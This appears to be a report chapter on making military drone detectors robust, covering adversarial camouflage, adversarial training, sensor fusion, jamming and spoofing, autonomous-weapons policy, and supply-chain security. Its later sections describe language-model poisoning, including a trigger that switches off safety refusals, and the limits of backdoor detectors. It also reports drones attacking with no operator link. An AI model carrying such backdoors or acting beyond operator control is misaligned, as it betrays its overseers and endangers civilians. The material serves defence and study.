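| YOLOv8n | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.5 |

The net effects come from unrounded rates. The ordinary marking accounts for about nine tenths of the effect on FCOS and YOLOv8n and two thirds on RetinaNet, but only 38% on Faster R-CNN. The paper gives the share as between one half and nine tenths, but Faster R-CNN falls below that range. The net effect was larger on segmentation models, at up to 59.6 points, but the model with that result located only 27% of the vehicles even without a pattern.

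The effects on the four detectors are small, but the simulation held back only three vehicles for testing, so the low rates may not hold for others. The team also put printed patterns on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from proportionally closer, so that each filled as many pixels as a full-size vehicle would. In 21 pairs of photographs at equivalent heights within the simulated range, the detector found the vehicle every time, with or without the pattern. With so few pairs, the pattern's true success rate could still be as high as 13.3% at 95% confidence, so the test cannot rule out the simulated rate of 12.1%. The pattern's only physical success came at a closer distance, outside the simulated range. The team estimates that about a hundred pairs would be needed to resolve the question, and makes no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors.

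A large control effect is bad for the defender because it shows that an opponent can cause many of the misses without an optimised pattern. In the invented tests, the drone missed 2% of unpainted vehicles and 15% of those carrying a pattern designed by testers who knew the type of model. Suppose that it also misses 9% when crews paint the same area in plain blocks of colour. The optimised pattern then adds only six percentage points, and the opponent can get the other seven without knowing anything about the model or spending $50,000 on the design. Developers can respond by adding vehicles with cargo, tarpaulins and odd markings to the training data, which costs far less than preparing for optimised patterns. They would not know to do this if they had tested only the optimised pattern.

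### Training on attacked examples

The most direct defence against a pattern is to include attacks in the training, known as adversarial training. In its standard form, developers look for the settings $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell(\theta;(x+\delta,\,y))\Big]$$

The symbols are those of the earlier risk formulas, with $\delta$ for a change to the image and $\Delta$ for the set of changes the opponent can make, such as any pattern on the roof. The inner part finds the most damaging change to each training image. The outer part then adjusts the model so that it makes few errors even on the altered images. Developers alternate between the two throughout training.

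The formula assumes a stronger opponent than the one who paints vehicles, because it allows a new pattern for every picture. Someone with a single design faces a harder problem:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(\theta;(x+\delta,y))\,]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell(\theta;(x+\delta,y))\Big]$$

In the comparison on 24 images, patterns fitted to each image defeated the model on all 24, while the general pattern defeated it on 14. Training against the fitted patterns is therefore cautious, but it may reduce ordinary performance to stop attacks that nobody can carry out.

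Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *ARMOR* that adversarial training on whole images can reduce accuracy on ordinary images by up to 20%, and that one version for detectors reduced average precision by 36%. Adversarial training also needs a lot of data, but a new site may supply only a few hundred labelled images. When Wang, Lau and colleagues tried it on a set of that size, training was unstable and gave poor results in every setting.

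ARMOR, their alternative, avoids the inner search. Developers first train the detector normally on images from the site. They then black out everything outside the labelled boxes around the cars and put patches of random pixels on the cars, so the detector has to recognise a partly covered car without help from the background. In a third phase, they add the original images back. Without this phase, the detector tended to report cars all over the background, and average precision against the strongest pattern was 0.30 instead of 0.97.

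Wang and colleagues used the side-street images that Du's team had collected, 780 for training and 63 for testing. The table gives the average score for real cars. The last column gives the scores under an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defence.

| Model | No pattern | Pattern made for the undefended model | Pattern made for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
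| Ordinary training on site images | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The other defences in the comparison, including one that tries to find and cover patterns before detection, scored between 0.14 and 0.30 in the last column. That column matters because ordinary training more than doubled the score against a borrowed pattern but gave no protection once the attacker designed a pattern for the new model.

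ARMOR's average score of 0.62 also calls for caution, because when Wang and colleagues varied the adaptive attack in five ways, the strongest version lowered the score to 0.48, just under the usual threshold of 0.5. Even with an average of 0.62, some cars would be missed, because the scores had a standard deviation of 0.20. If they followed a bell curve, which is only a rough assumption, about a quarter of the cars would fall below 0.5.

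In a physical test with printed patterns on car roofs, ARMOR scored 0.75, ordinary training 0.38 and the undefended model 0.01. These patterns were made for the undefended model, so no physical test covered adaptive patterns. ARMOR also did better on film from a moving drone over a car park, scoring 0.71 against adaptive patterns, compared with 0.43 for ordinary training. It was weaker on motion blur, scoring 0.65 on moving miniature cars without any pattern, compared with 0.95 for ordinary training.

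For the reconnaissance drone, the method looks worth trying because it needs only the labels that developers already have. But Wang and colleagues left out partly hidden cars, so their results don't show whether it works on vehicles under nets or at the tree line. Blacking out the background may hurt there, because tracks in the grass can help a model find a vehicle that is half under a branch. The evidence is also narrower than three papers would suggest, because the papers by Woo and Lee, by Du, and by Wang all relied on the same street.

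### Adding a thermal sensor

The studies of patterns tested only ordinary cameras. The drone has a thermal sensor as well, and how much it helps depends on how the software combines the two. Suppose that each sensor has its own detector, and that the drone reports a vehicle if either detector finds one. On open ground, the camera's detector misses 10% of vehicles and the thermal one 20% (all figures in this part are invented). If the errors are independent, the drone misses

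$$0.10 \times 0.20 = 2\%$$

A pattern that makes the camera's detector miss 75% of vehicles raises the combined miss rate to 15%, and one that defeated the camera completely would raise it only to 20%. The 45% miss rate that testers reached with a copy of the model could not happen with this arrangement unless the paint also hid the vehicle's heat. It could happen if the software merged both images and gave them to a single model, because the camera image might then lower the joint score. However, merging can find faint vehicles that neither detector would report alone, and reporting everything that either separate detector finds adds their false alarms together.

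The weak assumption is that the two sensors miss vehicles independently. If branches hide 31% of the vehicles along the tree line from both sensors, the drone misses about 32% of them, and better detectors could lower that only to 31%. A third sensor helps only if it can detect vehicles through the branches.

The drone needs a different rule for decoys. If it reported only vehicles that both detectors found, it would reject cold decoys but miss 28% of real vehicles on open ground. It should instead report every detection and mark those that both detectors made. Headquarters can then look at those first instead of choosing its ten follow-ups at random. The table gives the average number of real vehicles followed up, assuming that there are twenty real vehicles and twenty decoys and that a heated decoy looks like a vehicle to both sensors.

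| Opponent's choice | Ten at random | Both sensors first | Seven from both sensors, three from one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold decoys, uncovered vehicles | 5.2 | 10 | 7.7 |
| Heated decoys, vehicles under thermal covers | 4.8 | 0 | 2.3 |

Agreement between the sensors is very useful until the opponent finds out that headquarters relies on it. The opponent can then reverse the signal by heating the decoys and covering the vehicles, so that every follow-up goes to a decoy. "Both sensors first" beats choosing at random only if the opponent does this on fewer than half of all missions. Heaters and covers cost money and take time to fit, which favours the rule early in a campaign. Reserving three follow-ups sacrifices some of the benefit but gives headquarters a chance to notice that the rule has stopped working.

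The war in Ukraine should be the place to check such figures. The Ukrainian weapon maker Matviyuk considers autonomous targeting effective where targets are not camouflaged, but this judgement is anecdotal, includes no counts, and does not separate nets from decoys or thermal covers. A photograph of a destroyed decoy would also be weak evidence, because it would show that somebody attacked the decoy but not whether software or a pilot chose it, or whether a real vehicle escaped as a result. Useful field data would record how many real vehicles and decoys were in view, which of them the software reported, and what each sensor contributed.

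### Looking again and reporting doubt

Tracking software links detections across images, so the drone can report a vehicle based on several looks instead of one. If it missed 32% of vehicles on each look and the misses were independent, it would miss only about 3% three times in a row. But whatever caused the first miss, such as a tree trunk or a painted roof, is usually still there a second later, so most of the benefit comes from changing the view. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, the pattern stopped working on one segmentation model at steep angles, which suggests flying past a suspicious spot instead of hovering above it. The four detectors showed no clear dependence on angle, so the drone's team would have to test this on its own model.

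Woo and Lee recommend checking detections for consistency over time, but they did not test this. They also cite researchers who extended printed patterns to attack tracking itself. Tracking does little to expose decoys, since the object is still there each time the drone looks. A decoy's lack of movement may eventually show that it is fake, but this can take hours, during which the drone drains its battery and risks being shot down.

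The remaining option is to let the drone abstain, or report that it is unsure. Developers set a second, lower threshold and flag detections that score between the two for another look. This works if attacked vehicles score in that range. In Shrestha and colleagues' examples of successful attacks on a detector, the scores that remained were between 0.42 and 0.49, so a lower threshold of 0.4 would have caught them. In pictures from Du and colleagues, cars with patterns scored 0.288, 0.315 and 0.396, so catching all three would have required a threshold below 0.3. In Wang and colleagues' physical test, the undefended model's scores averaged 0.01, too low for any practical threshold to catch.

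Abstaining also requires confidence scores that reflect how often the model is right. In a calibrated model, for example, 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. The Air Force target recogniser whose estimated accuracy was 90%, but which was right only 25% of the time, would rarely have abstained. Developers can calibrate a model on data they hold, but its scores may become unreliable when an opponent uses a new disguise.

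A lower threshold produces more doubtful reports, and an opponent can add to them cheaply with sheets of metal and wrecked cars. If the drone sends thirty doubtful reports per mission (another invented figure) and headquarters can follow up only ten detections of any kind, most of the doubtful reports will go unchecked. Developers should therefore set the lower threshold according to how many reports staff can check. They should also let the drone continue its mission while it waits for an answer, so that the opponent can't use scrap to make it turn back.

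## Designing for jamming, spoofing and lost links

A drone that finds every vehicle is of little use if it reports the wrong locations or cannot report at all. The reconnaissance drone gets its position from satellites and receives commands over a radio link, and an opponent can interfere with both without affecting the detector.

### A missing signal and a false one

Jamming means transmitting noise on a receiver's frequencies so that it cannot pick out the signal it needs. Spoofing means transmitting an imitation of that signal with false content.

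Radio power falls with the square of distance, so in open air the ratio of jamming to signal at the drone is

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_J}{P_S}\left(\frac{d_S}{d_J}\right)^2$$

Here $P_J$ and $P_S$ are the power of the jammer and of the operator's transmitter, and $d_J$ and $d_S$ are their distances from the drone. The formula assumes similar antennas. Suppose an operator 10 kilometres from the target sends one watt, and a jammer beside the target sends ten watts (all figures in this part are invented). When the drone is halfway to the target, the jamming is 10 times as strong as the operator's signal. Two kilometres from the target it is 160 times as strong, and at 500 metres about 3,600 times. Good radios can work through jamming much stronger than the signal, but every link breaks at some ratio, usually close to the target. Satellite navigation is easier to jam because its transmitters are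 about 20,000 kilometres away.

Software can usually detect jamming because the receiver reports a lot of noise and no position. A spoofed receiver reports a false position with the usual format and confidence, so every program that relies on the position keeps using it. Authentication makes spoofing harder. Military GPS signals are encrypted, and Europe's Galileo satellites add a code that lets civil receivers check where a message came from. But many commercial receivers don't make this check, and authentication does not stop every kind of spoofing.

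Jamming and spoofing can ruin an AI system's output even when its model works perfectly, and a test on stored images would not reveal the problem. With spoofed position data, a detector may find 98% of the vehicles but report a false location for each. Software that merges reports from several drones may then count the same vehicle twice. If the detector runs at headquarters, a weak link also degrades the video it receives, which is a form of distribution shift.

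### Cross-checking the position

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation inside the drone and need no outside signal. Software adds up the accelerations to get speed, then adds up the speeds to get position, so errors grow quickly. A constant error $b$ in the measured acceleration leads after time $t$ to a position error of

$$e(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,t^2$$

If the drone's measured acceleration is off by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared, its position estimate is wrong by 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. Better sensors drift less but are heavier and more expensive.

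An aircraft can find its position by matching camera images of the ground below to stored images. The position error does not build up over time, but the method may fail in fog, over water or snow, and where shelling has changed the ground since the stored images were taken. It also uses computing power that the detector could use.

The drone can compare its sources and raise an alarm when they disagree. Suppose that satellite positions have a typical error (a standard deviation) of 5 metres in one direction and camera positions one of 15 metres. The typical difference between them is

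$$\sqrt{5^2 + 15^2} \approx 16 \text{ metres}$$

An alarm set at three times this value sounds when the difference exceeds about 47 metres. If the errors follow a bell curve, chance alone produces a larger difference in 0.27% of checks, so a drone that checks once a second would raise six or seven false alarms in a 40-minute flight. Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce this to about one false alarm in 57 flights if successive errors were independent. They often aren't, because a drone over badly mapped ground stays there for a while.

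While the camera works, the cross-check also prevents a spoofer from keeping the false position much more than 47 metres from the true one without triggering the alarm, however long the flight lasts. Inertial sensors alone set no such limit, because the alarm threshold has to grow with their drift, and a slowly drifting false position can stay within it. An error of 47 metres matters a great deal for a weapon flying to stored coordinates but hardly at all for reconnaissance, since the aircraft sent to follow up will still see the vehicle.

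When two navigation sources disagree, the software can detect that one is wrong but cannot tell which. A third source can identify the faulty one if it does not share a weakness with either of the others. Adding Galileo to GPS is therefore less useful than it looks, because their civil signals use overlapping frequencies and one jammer may block both.

### Protecting the link or needing it less

Radios can hop between frequencies or spread a signal across many of them, which forces a jammer to spread its power too. This usually lowers the data rate, which makes video poorer.

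A fibre-optic link carries commands and video through a thin glass fibre that unwinds behind the drone, so radio jamming cannot affect it and the drone gives off no radio signal that would help the opponent locate it. Both sides in Ukraine fly such drones. But the spool takes up weight that could have gone to batteries or payload, the fibre's length limits the range, and the fibre can snag or break. A fibre-optic link suits a one-way attack along a road better than a reconnaissance flight that circles a wooded valley for 40 minutes.

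Another response is to run the detector on the drone. Video might need four million bits per second, but a report with a vehicle's type, position and time fits into about 800 bits. A link that jamming has reduced to 10,000 bits per second is too slow for usable video but can still carry twelve such reports every second. If the link fails completely, the drone can store the reports until it returns.

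Running recognition on the drone helps defeat jamming, but it needs power and cooling, and the model has to be small enough for the drone's processor. Every flight also carries a copy of the detector over enemy territory, so developers should expect the opponent to capture one and use it to design patterns that fool the detector more reliably.

### How jamming removes the operator

Final guidance can also move on board. In many drones in the Ukraine war, AI takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The formula predicts the worst jamming over this stretch. A descending drone may also lose its link behind a hill or a building, and its software often can't distinguish this from jamming.

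At 25 metres per second, the last 500 metres take 20 seconds. Suppose that operators with a working link would call off 5% of attacks during that time, for example because the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance. Without the link, those attacks go ahead. If reasons to call off an attack arise at a steady rate, the share that operators would have stopped in the last $t$ seconds is

$$1 - 0.95^{\,t/20}$$

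From two kilometres away, the drone flies alone for 80 seconds and the share rises to about 19%. In the earlier example, a jammer would need about 23 times as much power to break the link at two kilometres as at 500 metres. The opponent can therefore partly control how long the drone flies unsupervised, and developers who respond to every stronger jammer by handing control to the drone earlier give up more and more of the operator's judgement.

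Public reports from Ukraine show both sides moving to drones that can keep operating without a radio link. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, a Russian attack drone that appeared in February 2025. It can operate where radio control is impossible and reportedly selects its own targets, and Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous. When Ukraine attacked Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators still chose the final targets on their screens, but the drones could correct their flight paths after losing the signal.

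In two cases from 2026, drones reportedly attacked without contact with an operator. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports a claim by the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that ten drones used onboard AI to find and attack Russian soldiers while cut off from communications. In July, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators found cameras and an Nvidia chip in it but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had flown fully autonomously.

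The first case rests on a maker's claim. The second has physical evidence, but a missing antenna shows only that nobody was steering the drone by radio. It might have chosen its own target or flown to a location stored before launch. If the commanders are right, it took 17 months to get from the V2U to a drone with no link to jam. That is a rough measure of the speed of adaptation, because drones become public some time after their first flight. An army that spent those months buying stronger jammers for control links could not use them against such a drone. The lack of a link also has a disadvantage for the attacker, who cannot call the drone back.

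None of these accounts gives a success rate. Calculating one would require counting every drone launched, including those that crashed on the way or hit a decoy, and comparing flights with and without jamming. Makers have good reason to publish the hits, and both armies to keep the other results secret.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, which the directive does not ban, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though it may use software to track the target and guide itself in.

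A working link therefore isn't the test. On a plain reading of the definitions, a lost link has these consequences:

| What the system does without a link | Likely category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the vehicle that the operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attacks tanks from one particular formation that the operator selected | Semi-autonomous, if it can still identify the formation | No |
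| Looks for any tank in the area | Autonomous | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
| Observes and reports, with no weapon on board | Outside the directive | No |

The second row is the hardest to apply. A Just Security article describes a swarm launched against a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive, and considers it unclear whether the drones may hunt for the individual tanks. An operator could decide if the link were working, but if it is jammed, the drones will do whatever their developers programmed them to do.

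Fibre-optic drones may also fall outside the directive, which excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand through a wire. The exclusion would presumably not cover a fibre-optic drone that selected its own targets.

Senior review requires three high-ranking officials to approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon can skip this review as semi-autonomous only if none of its modes is intended to work autonomously. A fallback mode can therefore change the category of the whole weapon. A drone designed to look for a new target after its link fails needs review, even if operators select the target on every ordinary flight.

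The directive has no separate rule for a lost link. It requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries" and to complete each engagement within the time, area and other limits that commanders intended. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. If jamming has cut off the operator, a drone that can no longer stay within its limits must break off, but one that is still tracking the selected vehicle inside the permitted area may continue.

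Spoofing may cause a drone to leave the permitted area while its software computes a position inside it. The cross-check on position therefore also tests whether the weapon is staying within the limits its commander set.

The directive exempts some defensive weapons from senior review because an operator supervises them. Its definition of a supervised weapon requires that the operator be able to stop an engagement even when the weapon fails, and it lists jamming, spoofing and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Developers would have trouble claiming this exemption for a weapon that its operator cannot stop once an opponent jams the link.

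If countermeasures change as quickly as they have in Ukraine, weapons could need frequent reviews. A modified weapon needs new approval if the countermeasures it is expected to face are so different that the earlier approval doesn't cover them. Developers can reduce the number of reviews by seeking approval for a broad range of jamming from the start, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in urgent cases. The directive also requires tests that show how quickly developers can reprogram the system, which is sensible if the opponent changes tactics every few months.

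This text may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days. That period ended in early September 2026, but no new version appears to have become public. A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote a letter raising concerns about any revision that compressed testing or curtailed human judgement. The Pentagon's own plans give his concern some basis. The speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems", according to targeting doctrine revised in April and reported in Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

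The directive requires AI in weapons to withstand spoofing and other attacks in accordance with a separate plan for responsible AI. But the US Government Accountability Office found that 29 of that plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, as Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports.

### Choosing a fallback mode

A fallback mode is the behavior a system switches to when it loses an input, a link or confidence in its output. Each mode gives a different advantage to an opponent who triggers it on purpose.

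| Fallback mode | Advantage | What the opponent gains |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or land | No movement on bad data | A stationary target, and perhaps a captured drone |
| Return | The drone usually survives | The end of the mission for the price of a jammer |
| Loiter | The link may come back | Time, a drained battery and a predictable flight path |
| Continue | The mission may still succeed | A system that nobody can correct or call back |

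Stopping can help an opponent, even though it looks like the safest of these options. The Wall Street Journal reported that boats rejected their inputs and sat idle in the water during a US Navy test of about 30 drone boats in May 2025. No opponent was involved, but one who could cause the same response could take the boats out of a battle without sinking them.

An idle boat is also an obstacle to other boats. Reuters reported that in a separate Navy test off California that July, one drone boat stalled, and another hit its side and vaulted over the deck while officials were trying to fix a software fault. The stalled boat may have behaved as its developers intended, but the boats around it also needed a rule for avoiding it.

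For the reconnaissance drone, continuing is the best response to a jammed link. In the threat model, jamming blocked all detections on 60% of missions and cut the average number of real vehicles that headquarters followed up from ten to four. A drone that turns back before it reaches the valley does nothing to improve this. Suppose instead that it continues, stores its detections and delivers them on landing, by which time half of the vehicles have moved. Headquarters still follows up ten detections after a jammed mission and finds five vehicles, so the average over all missions is

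$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 5 = 7$$

Jamming now spares three vehicles for $15,000, or two per $10,000, down from four per $10,000. The developers have made jamming worse value than either smoke or decoys without improving the radio.

This result does not apply to an armed drone, because continuing may kill someone the operator would have spared. The drone should break off by default, except in the last seconds of an attack on a target the operator selected. Developers can quantify this exception by setting a limit on the share of attacks that go ahead when an operator would have stopped them. In the invented example, a limit of 5% allows the drone to continue from 500 metres but not from two kilometres.

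The right mode also depends on what the drone has lost. If its position is doubtful but the link works, the operator may be able to locate it by recognising a road or a river in the video. If the link is lost but the position is reliable, the drone can finish its route. If both have failed, returning to base may be impossible because the drone has no reliable position to navigate from. A short flight towards friendly territory on inertial sensors is more realistic. It has to be short because the position error in the earlier example passes a kilometre after about seven and a half minutes.

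It also helps if the drone waits briefly before turning back when it loses its signal. If it turns back after one second, a brief burst of noise can end its mission. If it waits 30 seconds, the jammer has to keep transmitting, which gives other forces time to locate the jammer.

### Spectrum effects in testing

The fallback mode needs testing as much as the detector does. The Department of Defense's manual *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (DoDM 5000.99, 2024) provides a structure for that testing and treats the electromagnetic spectrum as a threat category alongside physical and cyber attack. It covers acquired systems in general, so it would apply to an unarmed reconnaissance drone, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover.

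Planning starts with a risk assessment based on the mission. To assess spectrum risks, the team lists the friendly, neutral and hostile transmitters the system may meet, with details such as frequency, power and location, and works out how their effects could change during the mission. Neutral transmitters matter because a crowded band can break a link without any hostile act. The team also uses the list to set $P_J$ and $d_J$ in the jamming formula, rather than guessing them.

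Testers then run two kinds of test. In cooperative tests, they agree the conditions with the system's owner and look for weaknesses. They could increase the jamming until the drone's link fails, or feed the drone false positions and time how long the alarm takes. In adversarial tests, a unit carries out its mission while others imitate the opponent. The jamming team should be free to choose when to jam, because a drone that handles a lost link well over open country may handle it badly while turning between two hills. The manual calls for spectrum teams certified by the armed services, and it allows simulation in place of live tests only after formal validation and accreditation.

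The evaluation covers whether an attack can reach the system, what damage it does to the mission, and whether the system and its crew recover. Recovery is easy to leave out. A test that ends when a drone boat stops safely would not show whether its crew can restart it, or how long that takes with 29 other boats waiting.

The manual also calls for the thresholds at which a system can work with a stated likelihood of success. The drone might, for example, deliver its detections within an hour on 90% of missions, as long as jamming is no more than 1,000 times as strong as the signal (these figures are also invented). This is much more useful to a commander than a statement that the link "resists jamming". It becomes part of the operating envelope, the conditions within which the system is claimed to work. Because opponents buy new jammers, the team has to update the risk assessment at every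 acquisition decision and throughout the drone's service.

Finally, the manual requires planners to consider coordinated attacks. The drone's team should therefore jam the link and set out decoys on the same mission. Each may look manageable alone, but with the link down, nobody at headquarters can ask the drone to take a second look at a suspicious vehicle. By the time the drone lands, the real vehicles may have left.

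## Securing data, models and commercial suppliers

Developers who test a drone against patterns, decoys and jamming assume that it carries the model they intended. An opponent who can change the training data or swap the model file before a mission may not need to disguise anything, and a supplier can change a model's behaviour without meaning harm. Ordinary tests may not reveal either change. Suppose someone has planted a backdoor that makes the drone ignore 95% of vehicles with an orange square on the roof. If none of the 1,000 vehicles in the developers' test has an orange square, the average miss rate will be 5%, the same as without the backdoor.

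### From the first image to the installed model

The table follows the drone's detector from data collection to installation.

| Step | What someone could change | Check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting images | The opponent stages scenes that the drone will film | Record where, when and how each image was taken | A staged scene with an accurate record |
| Labelling | A contractor's employee leaves certain vehicles unmarked | A second person relabels a sample | Wrong labels outside the sample |
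| Choosing a base model | Its publisher, or someone who altered the copy, plants a backdoor | Check the signature and scan for backdoors | A backdoor older than the signature, with a trigger the scan can't find |
| Training | An insider or intruder alters the data or the code | Restrict access, keep logs and repeat the training | Poisoned data, which gives the same result both times |
| Shrinking the model for the drone's processor | A compromised tool changes the model's settings | Repeat the tests on the final file | Behaviour that no test triggers |
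| Installation | Someone at the depot swaps the file | The drone checks the signature at start-up | A file signed with a stolen key |

A publisher uses a secret key to calculate a digital signature from a file, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file hasn't changed since. Provenance checks combine such signatures with records of where the data and models came from. These checks would expose a model swapped after signing, but they would miss a backdoor that was already there when the publisher signed the model, because the signature would still be valid. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, recommend combining provenance checks with careful data sourcing, input filtering and monitoring in use. They consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public data and ready-made models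 on which most developers rely.

Rechecking a sample works fairly well for a small data set. If developers recheck $s$ of $M$ images at random and $k$ of the images are poisoned, the chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned image is about

$$1-\left(1-\frac{s}{M}\right)^{k}$$

If 50 of 20,000 images are poisoned (again, invented figures), a random recheck of 500 has about a 72% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer still has to recognise it, which is easy if a vehicle has no label but much harder if the opponent staged the scene and the label is correct.

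### The 2025 poisoning study

Language models learn from far more text than anyone can read. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends instead on the number of poisoned documents. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

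The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (learned settings). Larger models received more text, usually about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran each set-up three times. The documents were meant to plant a harmless backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normally otherwise.

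At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model their share of the training text was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

Poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, about 22 times their share of the largest model's, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. Under the earlier assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the training data, attacking the largest model would have taken some 155,000 documents of the same length.

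Reading a random sample of the training data is unlikely to reveal the 250 poisoned documents. If the training documents averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be 260 million of them, and someone who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of finding any of the 250. Software can scan them all, but the defender has to specify what to look for, and a plausible article with one false detail is much harder to spot than gibberish. Souly and colleagues point out that the defender has one advantage, which is being able to inspect both the data and the trained model after the attacker has chosen the documents.

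The study doesn't settle how many documents a more dangerous backdoor would need. The team chose a simple behaviour, writing gibberish, partly because they could measure it without further training. A backdoor that made the staff tool drop reports of one river crossing would have to recognise the subject and otherwise summarise normally, which might take many more examples. Souly and colleagues describe such complex behaviour as an open question. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw model into a product. Earlier studies of this were inconclusive. In the team's own experiments with a different harmless backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

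The same team also tested poisoning during fine-tuning, the extra training on a smaller data set that adapts a finished model. A military customer would use fine-tuning to teach a commercial model its own report formats. The team poisoned the fine-tuning data so that a trigger would switch off the model's safety refusals. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. An insider at a contractor may therefore be a more realistic threat than someone planting web pages, because the insider knows which data set the military will use and can write to it directly.

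### Searching a finished model for backdoors

A customer who can't check the data can still examine the model. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began its TrojAI programme in 2020 to find out how well this works. Research teams submitted backdoor detectors, and evaluators ran them on unseen models with and without backdoors. Reese and colleagues wrote the final report.

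Two approaches to detecting backdoors emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's learned settings without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester also has similar models known to be clean or backdoored, but its performance drops sharply on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

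High scores in those competitions could be misleading. In a 2024 round on language models, the organisers included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time when the trigger was present, and four teams' best detectors separated backdoored from clean models perfectly. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Results varied widely, and the worst were little better than guessing. Twelve models is a very small sample, and in an earlier round on question-answering models the same kind of change had reduced performance only slightly. But a military opponent doesn't need a 95% success rate. A trigger that hid 12 of 20 vehicles would still be very useful, and a tester might miss it.

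Detectors also raised alarms about clean models. A shortcut that a model has learned by itself, such as relying on the background, may look like a deliberate backdoor. As an invented example, suppose that 5 of 1,000 models on offer have a backdoor, and that a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It will flag about 54 models, but only four or five of them will have a backdoor. This is tolerable for the drone, because developers can reject a flagged base model and choose another. They would be unwise to repair it instead, because Reese and colleagues describe complete removal of a backdoor as an unsolved problem. Some of the false alarms are also useful, because an opponent can exploit a shortcut that the model learned by itself.

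The conclusions are much worse for large language models. Reese and colleagues call these models a security crisis because they accept too many possible inputs to search, and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The programme did not cover models above about seven billion parameters, reasoning models or agents. Customers who use a model on the supplier's servers may not be able to run weight analysis, because it requires access to the model's weights.

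### The case against commercial foundation models

A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that commercial foundation models bring untraceable vulnerabilities into military systems. They start from the traceability normally required of military and safety-critical systems, which means documenting every component throughout development and manufacture. This documentation allows engineers to show that nobody has compromised any part of the process.

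Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial models cannot meet this requirement. Developers train them on huge collections of web text that outsiders can poison. The military customer also cannot identify the many people who select the data, label it and score the model's answers, any of whom could introduce a weakness, deliberately or by accident. Fine-tuning the model on military data doesn't remove what it learned earlier, and attackers may be able to bypass added safeguards. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that armed forces may need to separate their models from commercial ones.

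The poisoning study, published a year later, strengthens the first half of this argument by showing how small a harmful contribution can be. TrojAI's results also strengthen it by showing that a buyer can't count on finding the backdoor later. But neither supports the conclusion as clearly, because an insider can add 250 documents to a military data set too. Khlaaf and colleagues also concede that military-only models would still make errors and could still leak their training data, and they leave open whether armed forces could build such models without commercial sources.

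One reply is that commercial models are more capable. In unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), the consultancy Booz Allen reports that one analyst using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that had previously taken a larger team months. Booz Allen took part in Anthropic's own pilot programme, so the figure should be treated with some caution. A US official quoted by Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, did work in 20 minutes with Claude at home that took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to the government platform's lack of agents and connections to other software. Some of the advantage therefore comes from connections that military networks restrict for good reason, since each one gives an opponent another way in.

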